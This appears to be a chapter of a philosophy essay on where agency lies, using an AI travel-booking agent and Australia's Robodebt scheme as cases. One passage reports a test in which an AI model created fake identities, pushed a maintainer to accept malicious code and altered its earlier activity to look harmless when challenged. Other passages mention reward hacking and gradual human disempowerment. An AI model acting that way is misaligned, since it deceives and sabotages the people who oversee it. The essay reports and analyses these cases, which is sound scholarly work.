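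The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues more carefully for an equally surprising conclusion in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015). He starts from the materialist view that a brain is conscious because of how its physical parts are organised. The United States also has a vast number of parts that exchange information in complicated ways, and it monitors itself, responds to threats and pursues goals. To answer the objections that its citizens are separate bodies or are already conscious, Schwitzgebel imagines aliens, including intelligent creatures whose detached limbs communicate by light and others with insect colonies in their heads instead of brains. He argues that if we would accept that those aliens are conscious, we need a better reason to exclude a country.

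Schwitzgebel does not claim that the United States is conscious. A reader may take his argument as a reason to doubt materialism or our intuitions about what can be conscious. Stapleton and Froese offer one reason to deny that the country is conscious, which is that it has no single body in which to monitor and regulate its inner processes. Schwitzgebel could fairly ask why a single body matters, since his creatures with detached limbs seem to be conscious without one.

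Consciousness is also different from agency. List and Pettit's harbour board can make decisions without feeling anything. If the United States were conscious, every ship in its Navy would be part of a conscious being, but if one ran aground, investigators would still have to find out whether a sailor misread the alidade or the conning officer ignored the chart.

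## A chatbot and the software built around it: where the agent is

After a ship runs aground, investigators can question the sailor who took the bearings and the officer who gave the orders, but there are fewer people to question when software carries out a transaction. Suppose Nadia asks an AI agent to book flights and a hotel for a weekend in Lisbon for under £500. Her screen later shows "I've booked your trip". The "I" could refer to several things.

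A language model is a neural network trained to continue text and then to follow instructions. A language model that runs in a loop with memory and tools is usually called an "AI agent", but the name doesn't establish whether such a product acts by itself for a goal or norm.

### One booking, step by step

The details vary between products, but a booking might go like this:

1. A program around the model assembles a long text. It contains the developer's instructions, notes from Nadia's earlier trips, a list of tools and her request.
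2. The model calculates how probable each possible next word or word fragment is. The program picks one and adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again.
3. Some of the new text has a format that the program treats as a command, such as a search for flights. The program runs the search and adds the results to the text.
4. The model continues the longer text. If the first hotel is full, the likely continuation is a search for another one. The program may save a note about the failed attempt.
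5. The program pays with Nadia's card, perhaps after asking her to confirm, and displays the final message.

This gives six candidates for the agent. The *weights* are the billions of numbers set during training, and they are the same for every customer. The *running instance* is a calculation that uses those weights on particular machines. The *character* is the polite travel assistant who seems to be writing the messages. The *loop* is the model, the program around it, the notes and the tools working together. The other two are Nadia and the company that trained the model and, in this example, also sells the product.

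### Where the goals come from

Nadia sets the goal of a weekend in Lisbon for under £500. The developer's instructions add other goals, such as asking before paying. Some of these, such as favouring hotels that pay a commission, may conflict with hers.

Training contributes less directly. Engineers first adjust the weights to reduce errors in predicting text, and later to make helpful answers more likely. This doesn't show that the finished model aims at low error or at being helpful. Evolution favoured bacteria whose receptors led them to food, but a bacterium that swims towards a sugar it can't digest is not aiming at the food its ancestors ate. Training clearly leaves the model with tendencies, including a tendency to take up whatever goal the text contains.

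Further goals arise during the task. If the hotel is full, finding another becomes a goal, although Nadia never mentioned it. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) calls such goals instrumental, because they help a system reach the goal someone gave it. He cites a report by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute on tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. While pursuing its assigned goal, the model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to get one maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone challenged the model, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

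Fourie rightly treats this incident as anecdotal evidence. He also thinks instrumental goals could make it impossible to attribute some effects to human actions. That claim is too strong here, because people chose the model, the goal and the test, even if nobody planned the fake identities.

### The four tests

| Candidate | Boundary | Source | Goal | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Clear, a fixed set of numbers | Do nothing until a program runs them | General tendencies, but no trip | Explain behaviour common to all customers |
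| Running instance | Clear at one moment, but the work can move between machines | Produces text when the program starts it | Whatever the text contains | Helps engineers trace a fault |
| Character | Depends on the conversation | Seems to act, but can do nothing without the loop | Nadia's, as the messages present it | Predicts tone and some choices |
| Loop | Fairly clear, though its tools run on other firms' computers | Selects steps and corrects them after Nadia's request | Nadia's, the developer's and those that arise on the way | Predicts the booking and shows where to stop it |
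| Nadia | Clear | Starts the booking and can cancel it | Her own | Explains why there is a trip at all |
| Company | Fairly clear, since the law defines it | Trains the model and writes the instructions | Its own, such as keeping customers | Shows who can change the design |

Of the software candidates, the loop is the most plausible agent. To stop a payment to the wrong hotel, someone has to interrupt the loop, and erasing one copy of the weights would achieve little. But the loop's main goal comes from Nadia, and she meets the goal test better than any of the software. The appeals court in Amazon's case against Perplexity likewise treated the customer as the one who enters the store.

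Given these results, the loop could still be either an agent that works for Nadia, as a human travel agent would, or an elaborate tool she uses to book her own trip.

### An easy yes and a careful no

Functionalists define mental states by how they connect inputs, outputs and other states. Someone who reads that it will rain concludes that they should take an umbrella, and a language model can draw the same conclusion. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) accept that on this view it is hard to deny that language models are agents. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, for instance, calls such systems "agency without intelligence", because they can perform tasks without anyone directing each step.

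Barandiaran and Almendros find this too generous, because not every output is an action. Reaching for a bicycle is an action, but being blown towards it by the wind is not. This comparison works against anyone who counts all outputs as actions, but less well against a functionalist who points to the full hotel, because the loop tries another hotel, while the wind does not change course to reach the bicycle. The remaining disagreement is whether correcting errors is enough for having a goal, or whether success must also matter to the system.

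Barandiaran helped to formulate the three conditions that a swimming bacterium can meet, and he and Almendros now apply them to ChatGPT.

On **individuality**, they argue that an agent must produce or at least sustain itself. A language model does neither, since engineers build and maintain it. It is also hard to identify which system would be the agent, because the text passes through a series of fixed mathematical operations and the hardware could run another program equally well.

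On **normativity**, Barandiaran and Almendros argue that an agent has norms of its own because it risks breaking down unless it acts. ChatGPT faces no such risk, and its engineers chose the measure of error used to train it. A model can often identify a mistake in its earlier output when asked, they add, but will not do so unprompted. They take this as a sign that getting the answer right makes no difference to the model.

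On **interactional asymmetry**, they conclude that a model with memory and tools can partly escape being reactive, though it is still not an agent because it fails the other two conditions. A prompt sets the model going, and they compare what follows to something rolling downhill. But each new word becomes part of the text that determines the next one, so the model changes the slope as it rolls. Memory and tools increase this effect.

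### Which objections have aged

Barandiaran and Almendros write that a model has no internal memory, and that after training, nothing it processes leaves a trace in it. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. Their claim about memory is still true of the model's fixed weights, but it poorly describes a 2026 product that saves notes and consults them a month later. The comparison also weakens their case, because the man in *Memento* is plainly an agent. If notes can restore his agency, the lack of an internal memory can't be what rules out the loop as an agent.

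The claim that models merely react is also outdated. Mythos 5 took a series of steps that depended on what other people did, and it changed course when someone challenged it. Nadia's request did start the booking, but employees often start work because a manager asks them to.

The claim about mistakes applies to a model that only answers questions. In the loop, a declined payment produces an error message that becomes part of the text, so the prompt comes from the outside world. Barandiaran and Almendros were right to worry about errors when nobody is watching. Their example is a cake recipe that is 98 per cent correct but ends with eggshells in the mixture and the cake in the fridge. Suppose a booking takes 50 steps, each with an independent 98 per cent chance of being right, and a single error ruins the trip. The chance of success is 0.98 to the fiftieth power, or about 36 per cent. If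 the loop catches and repairs nine errors in ten, each step is effectively 99.8 per cent reliable, and the chance of success rises to about 90 per cent.

This makes the functionalist's case stronger than it was for a simple chatbot, but it doesn't address the other half of the argument. Booking the right or wrong hotel doesn't affect whether the loop's parts hold together. If the trip goes wrong, Nadia loses her weekend and the company may lose a customer, but no part of the loop deteriorates.

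The saved notes resemble a network of habits, which enactivists allow can be autonomous. A note that Nadia dislikes early flights shapes the next booking, which may produce further notes. But unlike a runner's habit, which fades without running, a file stays in storage whether or not any program opens it. The notes can support one another without being precarious, so they don't seem to provide a stake.

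It would be harder to deny agency to a program that booked trips for a fee and spent its earnings on renting the computers it ran on. If it booked badly, it would run out of money and stop, so its running and its earnings would depend on each other. Other people would still maintain the machines, but city dwellers also depend on farmers. Barandiaran and Almendros allow for such a program when they write that new forms of digital agency may yet be discovered. They also suggest that the lack of self-made norms may be a safety feature, since an assistant that could create its own norms could also revolt.

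Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, would deny that even this program wanted anything. He argues that in living things, thinking and physical upkeep are a single process that draws on random fluctuations in the body. A digital computer suppresses such fluctuations so that its programs run reliably. He cites reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers intended, as a symptom of missing motivation. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for detecting no mess might switch off its camera.

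That is weak evidence, because people with motives of their own do the same. A call-centre worker whose bonus depends on short calls may hang up. Kiefer also uses "life" so broadly that it covers a fire, and he admits that his account seems at first to exclude nothing. More usefully, he suggests that there may be no coherent agent at the scale at which we find AI systems intelligent. This fits the character in Nadia's messages, who has a manner but can't pay for a hotel. It fits the loop less well, because the loop controls something, even though it doesn't organise itself.

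### A library that talks

Barandiaran and Almendros call a language model an "interlocutor automaton" rather than an agent. An automaton carries out complicated operations without human help but cannot set its own norms. The model is an interlocutor both because it can hold up its side of a conversation and because it serves as an intermediary between people and the mass of writing it was trained on. Barandiaran and Almendros also call it a "library-that-talks".

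The idea helps explain why a thing without purposes can produce purposeful text. People with purposes wrote the training material, so an itinerary generated from it has the structure of a human plan. Later training keeps the output within limits people find acceptable. Dennett's intentional stance therefore predicts the model's output well, and we can explain why without supposing that the model wants Nadia to enjoy Lisbon.

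Users supply the rest, because people in conversation complete one another's acts, for example by answering a question. They can do this even with an absent friend they imagine. Barandiaran and Almendros compare ChatGPT to a phantom whose words come from outside the user. So Nadia may experience "I've booked your trip" as someone's report even if no one is making it.

They think a person and a model can be more closely joined than this. They call the result "midtended" agency, since it falls between "intended" and "extended". Their argument starts from two feedback loops in ordinary writing: the words on the page prompt the next ones, and the writer steps back and edits. Both loops centre on the writer, because paper contributes very little. A program that completes sentences in the writer's own style becomes part of the first loop, and she may feel that a sentence is hers although she didn't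 write it.

Planning a trip can work this way. Nadia may begin with a vague wish for somewhere warm, see the program suggest Lisbon before she has thought of it, and soon regard Lisbon as her own idea. The program has then helped form her goal, which Otto's notebook never did for him, so it is a better example for the extended view. However, a friend could also have suggested Lisbon, and the plan would still have become Nadia's when she adopted it. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves describe the person as the autonomous agent who takes the result as her own. Their idea also applies only while she is taking part. If she sends her request and goes to bed, she has delegated the booking, and the program's work no longer blends with her thinking.

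### Which thing are we talking to?

David Chalmers, who invented Otto with Clark, has a more favourable view of the software. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he argues that we are talking to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He uses the prefix to set aside whether the states are real. Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. Nadia's assistant quasi-believes that the first hotel is full if it behaves as though the hotel is full.

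This is close to the intentional stance, but Chalmers adds a proposal about boundaries. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) lists the four candidates Chalmers considers for the quasi-agent: the model, an instance on particular hardware, a virtual instance and a conversation thread. Chalmers chooses the thread, meaning the conversation and its memory. There are good reasons to prefer the thread to the model and the hardware, since the same model may be helping Nadia towards Lisbon and someone else towards Oslo at the same moment, and different machines may handle successive messages in one conversation.

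In discussing Chalmers's view, *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* draws a parallel with an online shopping cart, which keeps its contents even if a different computer handles each click. The essay replies to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who fears that millions of users will attribute consciousness to AI systems because they have the illusion of a persisting conversation partner. The cart example answers part of Birch's argument by showing that something can persist without staying on one machine, but it doesn't show that the persisting thing is conscious, or even that it acts.

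The thread is a natural boundary for a chatbot, but less so for an AI agent. A program may use one thread to book flights and another to book hotels, and save notes that a third thread will use next month. By Chalmers's standard, several quasi-agents would then have booked the trip, perhaps without any of them having the whole plan, while the loop includes all of them.

Congdon complains that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics and neglects what the encounter is like for the user. Barandiaran and Almendros partly fill that gap with their concept of the phantom. But Nadia can't tell from her impression of a single helpful assistant how many threads chose her hotel.

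### A predictor that has begun to see its own hand

Chalmers and the enactivists start from the finished product, while Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, start from prediction, which engineers train the model to do. According to active inference, the theory Friston applied to his particle soup, living things perceive and act to reduce the difference between what they predict and what they sense. Kulveit and colleagues see training a language model as a strange form of perception, with text as the sensory input. They count the model's outputs as actions because people post them online, follow the plans in them or feed them into other software.

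They found one main difference from living things. Someone who moves a hand sees it move at once, as Kulveit puts it in an interview with Filan, in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. A model's output could affect what the model had learned only by entering the training data of a successor, which might take a year. Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to shorten this delay in three ways:

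- Text from one model gets into the training data of the next.
- Developers use conversations with customers to adjust later versions.
- The model updates continuously as people respond to it.

Nadia's loop takes a shorter route, in which a search result returns within seconds and changes the next step without changing the model's weights. Kulveit and colleagues regarded web search as a minimal version of the missing feedback, because nothing from it carried over into training. But this minimal feedback lets an AI agent recover when a hotel is full. It also gives the loop the kind of circuit that Bateson thought a computer always lacked unless a person was part of it.

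Kulveit and colleagues predict that tighter feedback will lead models to change the world to match their predictions. But prediction alone doesn't provide a useful goal. In the interview with Filan, Kulveit says that a system guided only by prediction would mostly try to make its surroundings more predictable. Animals avoid this because evolution has fixed some of their expectations, such as a normal body temperature, so a cold animal keeps registering a prediction error until it warms up. In the booking, the goal has to come from Nadia's request and the company's training.

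Filan also asks why, when a person predicts that she will see a cup in her hand, looking at a picture of a cup doesn't remove the prediction error. The problem is acute for language models, because "your flight is booked" is equally good text whether or not the airline has issued a ticket. A booking system therefore needs a way to check the airline's records. The check can show whether the statement is true, but it doesn't give the system a reason of its own to care whether it is.

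### Agency relative to a frame

Barandiaran and Almendros and the functionalists disagree about whether the loop is an agent, but both assume that the question has an answer. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that it has none until someone specifies a reference frame. They use the conditions that Barandiaran and his co-authors set out in 2009, counting goals and adaptivity separately, and claim that each depends on a choice:

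- For the boundary, one can include a person's stick or leave it out, or include only some layers of a neural network.
- For the source of action, the result depends on which variables appear in the causal model.
- For the goal, one needs a standard that separates meaningful goals from trivial ones.
- For adaptivity, one has to decide which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

If a system's goal gives every outcome a value of zero, anything the system does is optimal, so its behaviour alone can never rule out that it has this empty goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees can be described as aiming at 20 degrees. To exclude such cases, we need a further principle, for instance that a goal-based explanation should be simple or help us make predictions.

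Abel and colleagues are right that we need such choices. In Nadia's case, the system remembers her if the boundary includes the notes, but otherwise it has no memory and receives a reminder. They also call the choices arbitrary, which doesn't follow, because someone who wants to stop a payment has a good reason to draw the boundary around the loop. They acknowledge that how to select a frame is an open question and that they have no formal proof of their claim.

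Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence would make agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. This doesn't necessarily follow, since a train's speed depends on a frame of reference, yet the train really moves relative to the track. The comparison is imperfect because physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, but nobody has a rule for converting agency.

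### Grading and measuring artificial agency

Kagan and colleagues offer a measure that is supposed to depend on a system's internal workings. They sort systems into three classes:

- Class I systems only scale their input or add noise to it, so an observer could work out the input from the output.
- Class II systems transform the input by a fixed rule and may retain some effect of the past.
- Class III systems change the rule itself as a result of what they have done.

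In the simplest Class III system, *I* is the input, *R* the response and *T* the rule that turns one into the other:

*R*(*t*) = *T*<sub>*t*</sub>[*I*(*t*)] + noise

*T*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *G*(*T*<sub>*t*</sub>, *R*(*t*))

The difference is in the second line, where *G* updates the rule after each response. Kagan and colleagues tested the idea on simulated memristors, electrical components whose resistance depends on the voltage they received earlier. Under a regular signal, an ordinary memristor settled into the same pattern each time, while one with added adaptive mechanisms kept changing its sensitivity and timing. Kagan and colleagues hold that only Class III systems can be agents, but that belonging to the class is not enough.

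They don't classify language models, but a model with fixed weights transforms text by a fixed rule, so it seems to belong to Class II. A note saved during last month's booking records that Nadia dislikes early flights, so the same request produces a different result today. If we count the notes as part of the system, it belongs to Class III, because its own activity has changed its rule. It stays in Class II if we count them as input. The measure was meant to avoid Abel and colleagues' conclusion, but it can't give a result until we choose the system's boundary.

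The mathematics also poses a difficulty, because we can redescribe every Class III system of this form as a larger system with a fixed rule. We treat *T* as one more quantity that the system remembers, and *G* is then the fixed rule for updating it. Kagan and colleagues therefore need a reason to count the ordinary memristor's changing resistance as memory but the adaptive one's changing sensitivity as a new rule.

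Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, sort systems into two distinct groups rather than placing them on a scale. They call a system "agential" if it produces and maintains itself, as only organisms now do, and "agentic" if it merely gives an impression of agency. They class AI agents as agentic. They recommend describing such systems as operations on large arrays of numbers, since words such as "belief" add nothing to the mathematics.

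The distinction is useful, and it agrees with the enactive verdict. But it is easy to predict from Nadia's goal that the loop will try a second hotel, and nobody could predict that from the arrays. Barandiaran and Almendros, who also deny that models are agents, similarly argue against dismissing models as mere statistics, because a description of a person's neurons would sound equally mindless. What matters, they argue, is how the parts are organised.

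Other proposals replace the yes-or-no question with a profile. Fourie describes one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who grade AI systems by autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Such a profile is useful in practice even if the enactivists are right. If Nadia sets a £500 limit on the card, she reduces the loop's efficacy without changing its other grades. If the developer requires her approval before each payment, the loop becomes less autonomous.

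Fourie asks what type of agency a system might have. He combines three distinctions: moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. Of the eight combinations, he considers three conventional, such as the corporation as a collective legal agent, and three contested. He calls the other two, the individual non-human moral agent and the individual non-human legal agent, controversial. He thinks it unlikely that any AI system is a moral agent, but wants lawmakers to consider legal agency separately, because an entity can perform acts with legal consequences without meeting the demanding standards of morality.

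He also separates legal personhood, the capacity to have rights and duties, from legal agency, the ability to change them by acting. A newborn baby has the first but can't sign a contract. Nadia's booking software is in some ways the reverse, because it can complete a purchase that changes her rights and duties but has none of its own. A legislature could give it some, as has been done for corporations. But a corporation can pay compensation because it owns property. If the software booked the wrong weekend, it couldn't refund Nadia unless somebody had given it money.

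## An automated debt scheme: goals and blame inside an institution

Nadia can complain to the company that sold her the booking software, but it is harder to know whom to blame when software works inside a government. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing the government money. The software did only simple arithmetic, but the tax office, two departments and a Cabinet committee all had a part in what it did.

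### Where the scheme came from

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, traced the proposal to officials in the Department of Human Services, which paid out benefits. The Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy. According to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, Human Services set out the main features of the scheme in June 2014. Social Services consulted its own lawyers, who advised in November that the proposed averaging of incomes "did not accord with legislation". Holmes found no evidence that Human Services heard of this advice at the time.

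The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes what happened next. In February 2015 Human Services took the idea to Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister. By Holmes's account, the department's brief linked averaging to 866,857 checks on benefit recipients and savings of about 1 billion Australian dollars, and in it the department recognised that the law would have to change. Morrison authorised further work. In March a Cabinet committee approved the scheme as one of 51 budget proposals from his portfolio. The version the committee received did not mention averaging or the legal difficulty.

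Human Services piloted the scheme in 2015 and pursued supposed debts going back to 2010. After heavy public criticism, it paused the scheme in January 2017 to make improvements. In April the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme was consistent with the law, and the scheme resumed. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, two months after its most senior legal adviser said aspects of the method were unlawful.

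### How averaging created debts

The software took a person's annual wages from tax records and divided them by 26, the number of fortnights in a year. It compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove that they had not hidden any income. It treated any difference they couldn't explain as undeclared earnings and demanded repayment.

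Suppose Mia earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year. For the other half she earns nothing, draws benefits, and truthfully reports no income. Her wages for the year, $26,000, average $1,000 a fortnight. The system infers that she hid $1,000 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits, or $13,000 altogether.

The size of her debt depends on the benefit rules. In this simplified version, the full benefit is $500 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100.

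| Per fortnight | Half-year in work | Half-year on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged income | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | $500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | Not claimed | $50 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | $450 |

Mia receives a demand for 13 × $450, or $5,850, although she owes nothing. Averaging understates her income in the first half of the year and overstates it by the same amount in the second. The errors don't cancel out, because she claims benefits only in the second half.

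Suppose Tom earns $1,000 every fortnight for a year, claims benefits for half the year and reports no income. Tom has been cheating, but his yearly wages and his reports to the department are identical to Mia's, so the department can't tell the two apart by any calculation from those figures alone. Somebody has to look at payslips or ask an employer.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers searched for evidence of a recipient's income, and according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission they averaged income only as a last resort. The new system left the search to the recipient. Holmes's report, in a passage reposted by Self-Employed Australia, criticises internal legal advice for seeming to assume that anyone with a debt based on averaging must have failed to report a change in income. Officials could then add a penalty to the debt.

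Mia's pattern of work is common among people on benefits. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, Professor Peter Whiteford, who warned about averaging in 2017, points out that Australia had amended its social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual jobs. Recipients who took these jobs were the most likely to have uneven earnings.

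*Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a royal commission, estimates that the government raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost $752 million in repayments. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that some people went without food and some took their own lives.

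The government later cancelled the debts and refunded what it had collected. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes a first settlement that added $112 million in 2021. More than half of the people it covered received less than $300, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. SBS notes that the settlement did not reflect what the Royal Commission later uncovered, and that the claimants' lawyers appealed.

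In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further $475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the lawyers expect to start making payments between October 2026 and March 2027. The New Daily puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. The scheme had been part of a package that was supposed to save $1.5 billion.

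### Where the agency lay

The software is the weakest candidate for the agent. Nadia's booking loop tried another hotel when the first was full, but the debt software applied one rule to everybody and would have kept applying it however many false debts resulted. Mia could correct her own debt if she had kept her payslips, but only officials could correct the method. They used the software as Davidson's man used the switch and the wiring.

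The officials were agents by any standard. Each acted for reasons, and Davidson's account explains such actions well. But no official carried out the whole scheme, and very few may have intended to take money from people who owed nothing.

The department is a better candidate for the agent behind the whole scheme. It ran the scheme under two successive heads, and when criticism interrupted the work in 2017, it repaired the scheme and resumed it. Levin requires this kind of persistence before he credits a system with a goal. A summary of Holmes's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet records her surprise at how far public servants would go to oblige ministers "on a quest for savings".

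People could work on the scheme without sharing that goal. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* lists public servants among those who repeatedly raised concerns. The statement comes from political opponents of the government that ran the scheme, but Holmes also recommended that managers consult front-line staff about new programmes and act on what they hear. Someone answering the phones could want to help callers even though their work contributed to the savings target.

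Savings may not have remained the goal throughout. A wish to avoid embarrassment explains some of what officials did in 2017 equally well. The management theorist Stafford Beer used to say that the purpose of a system is what it does. By that maxim, the purpose of Robodebt was to collect money from people who didn't owe it. The maxim is a useful reply to anyone who excuses a harmful scheme by its good intentions, but it also counts any mistake that lasts long enough as a purpose.

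The widest candidate for the agent includes the tax office, the Cabinet, the debt collectors and the Ombudsman. All of them influenced what happened, so Bateson would have counted them as part of the circuit. But Human Services misled the Ombudsman. If both were parts of one agent, we would have to say that the agent deceived itself, as Otto and his notebook would have done when the nephew forged the address.

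### How Cabinet approved what it had not read

The nested view is most helpful in explaining how a group of ministers could approve averaging without necessarily knowing about it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that the trouble began when Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, told two Social Services officials that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew and intended that averaging would be central to it.

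By late March both officials had concluded that the scheme needed no new law. The head of their department signed the proposal, and the Department of Finance wrote a summary of it. The Cabinet committee met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks, and its members usually worked from such summaries and barely looked at the proposals. Each level relied on the one below. Studying only the ministers' beliefs would not show how averaging became government policy, just as questioning only the plotter would not show how the *Palau* found its position.

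However, the same description can make Robodebt look like something that merely happened to the people inside it. Kilgour found that Withnell and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. In 2015, Wilson accepted assurances that the scheme would not use averaging, but she later learned that it did. When the Ombudsman investigated in 2017, Wilson did not disclose this and supported the claim that the scheme was lawful. An account that mentions only what "Social Services" told the Ombudsman leaves out her choice.

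Blaming officials as a group would also be unfair to some of them. Holmes had referred six people for investigation. Kilgour concluded that the other four had not been corrupt, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services when the scheme began. She held that Morrison had relied on his department, as ministers must, and that the departments had failed to tell him the law needed changing.

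Kilgour also accepted that two officials who worked on the scheme honestly saw no difference in principle between automatic averaging and the old use of averaging as a last resort. She suspected that Withnell may have believed this too. If he did, he didn't think the scheme was illegal, but misleading his colleagues about how it would work is still a reason to blame him.

Corruption is a narrow standard, though. A separate disciplinary inquiry found in 2024 that a later head of Human Services had misrepresented legal advice and been slow to tell the minister that averaging was unlawful. Kilgour agreed with many of Holmes's criticisms of serious maladministration. She also quoted Justice Murphy, who approved the first settlement. He wrote in 2021, before the Royal Commission had heard any evidence, that a "stuff up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. The later findings suggest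 that Robodebt was largely a stuff-up that a few people then helped to conceal.

### Gaps, crumple zones and sinks

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. If a machine changes its own rules as it gains experience, its maker and user may be unable to predict or control what it will do, so nobody meets the usual conditions for blame.

Robodebt leaves no such gap, because Mia's false debt follows from one division and one subtraction. Blame is hard to assign because so many people were involved. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, without reference to learning machines. Matthias's argument would apply better to a system that taught itself whom to investigate. Even then, the officials who put an unpredictable system in charge of people's benefits could be held responsible for that decision.

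The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish was concerned that human operators would be wrongly blamed for failures of automated systems over which they had little control. She called such an operator a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. An example is a pilot who is blamed after having to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnects.

Human Services put its own clients in a similar position. Recipients had to find evidence of what they had earned up to five years earlier, and if they couldn't, the department treated the error in its method as their dishonesty. This stretches Elish's idea, which was about operators, but the resemblance is close. It is less convincing to call Withnell and Wilson crumple zones on the grounds that the ministers went free, because Kilgour blamed the two for their own statements and omissions, which they could control.

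The philosopher Luciano Floridi's 2016 theory of faultless responsibility deals with harms that result from many actions that are neither good nor bad in themselves. He proposes that everyone whose action helped cause the harm should bear full responsibility by default, whatever they intended, so that the whole network becomes more careful. Similarly, strict liability in law can make a factory pay for pollution even if the factory took precautions.

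This suits a tax official who supplied accurate figures and a programmer who wrote the instruction to divide by 26. Mia's debt depended on both, and if both had expected to share responsibility, one of them might have asked what the average was for. But it would be wrong to hold them responsible in the same way as an official who deliberately misled colleagues. Floridi can reply that his theory covers only morally neutral actions, and that ordinary blame applies to deceit. That is fair, but it means an investigator has to work out who did something wrong before applying the theory to everyone else.

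Dan Davies's idea of an accountability sink explains more about this case. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Davies uses the term for an arrangement that hands decisions to a rule or procedure, so that complaints never reach anyone who can change it. An airline employee at the gate, for instance, cannot change the policy that leaves a passenger stranded.

Robodebt had several accountability sinks. Staff could review one person's debt but not the method. A tribunal could overturn a debt, but it did not routinely publish such rulings, so a win for one person did little to help others. Holmes recommended that the tribunal's successor publish the important ones. Even the budget proposal had a checklist that ministers could rely on instead of asking about the law.

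The later investigations ran into a similar difficulty. In 2024 the anti-corruption body at first declined to examine the six referrals. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* reproduces its reasons, which were that Holmes had already examined the conduct and that another agency could impose sanctions. An inspector then found that the body's head had mishandled a conflict of interest, and an independent reviewer decided that the investigation should go ahead. The investigation ended without referring Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions from its hearings would be inadmissible in a criminal trial. That rule protects witnesses, but here it also kept the investigation's findings from reaching a court that could punish the conduct.

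Davies's idea still needs to leave room for individual choices. The Ombudsman was supposed to take complaints past the front-line staff to the people in charge, but this failed partly because Wilson set out to mislead the Ombudsman's office.

### Spreading agency without spreading blame

All this suggests that recognising a larger agent need not let individuals off, because sharing blame with others does not reduce each person's own. If two people steal a piano together, each is fully to blame for the theft. Similarly, a department can meet List and Pettit's conditions for blaming a group while an official inside it remains fully to blame for what she did.

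Different parties can also bear different kinds of responsibility. The software was a cause of Mia's debt, the officials who misled others deserve moral blame, and the Commonwealth has to pay compensation. Some of that money comes from taxpayers who had no part in the scheme, and a few of them probably received false debts themselves.

The reply is sound, but we can accept it without deciding whether the department has a mind of its own. Thinking about the larger system is more useful for deciding what to fix. Punishing two retired officials would have left the checklist as it was, so Holmes recommended that every budget proposal state whether it needs new legislation and include any legal advice on the question. The government told Kilgour in February 2026 that it had made these changes. Holmes also wanted outside experts to be able to examine the algorithms behind automated decisions and,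 to hold individuals accountable, wanted disciplinary bodies to be able to act against former heads of agencies.

### When institutions need fewer people

Robodebt also reduced the number of staff the department needed for each check. According to the passage Self-Employed Australia reposted, staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 files with discrepancies for each tax year. Manual review could not have handled 866,857 checks at a reasonable cost. Automation made that many checks affordable by removing the officer who would have telephoned Mia's employer and might have noticed that she owed nothing.

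*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, makes a much broader argument about what happens when institutions stop needing people. They first observe that states and companies serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can run without people. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a company needs workers. People who are treated badly enough can strike, leave or refuse to carry out orders.

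If AI systems do most of this work more cheaply, that pressure weakens. An institution can then pursue revenue, growth or security with less regard for the people it affects. Changes in one area can speed up changes in another, for example when companies that no longer need many workers use their profits to influence the law. All of this can happen without any AI system seizing power or deceiving anybody. Each step may look sensible to the manager who takes it, because a competitor that automates first will have lower costs.

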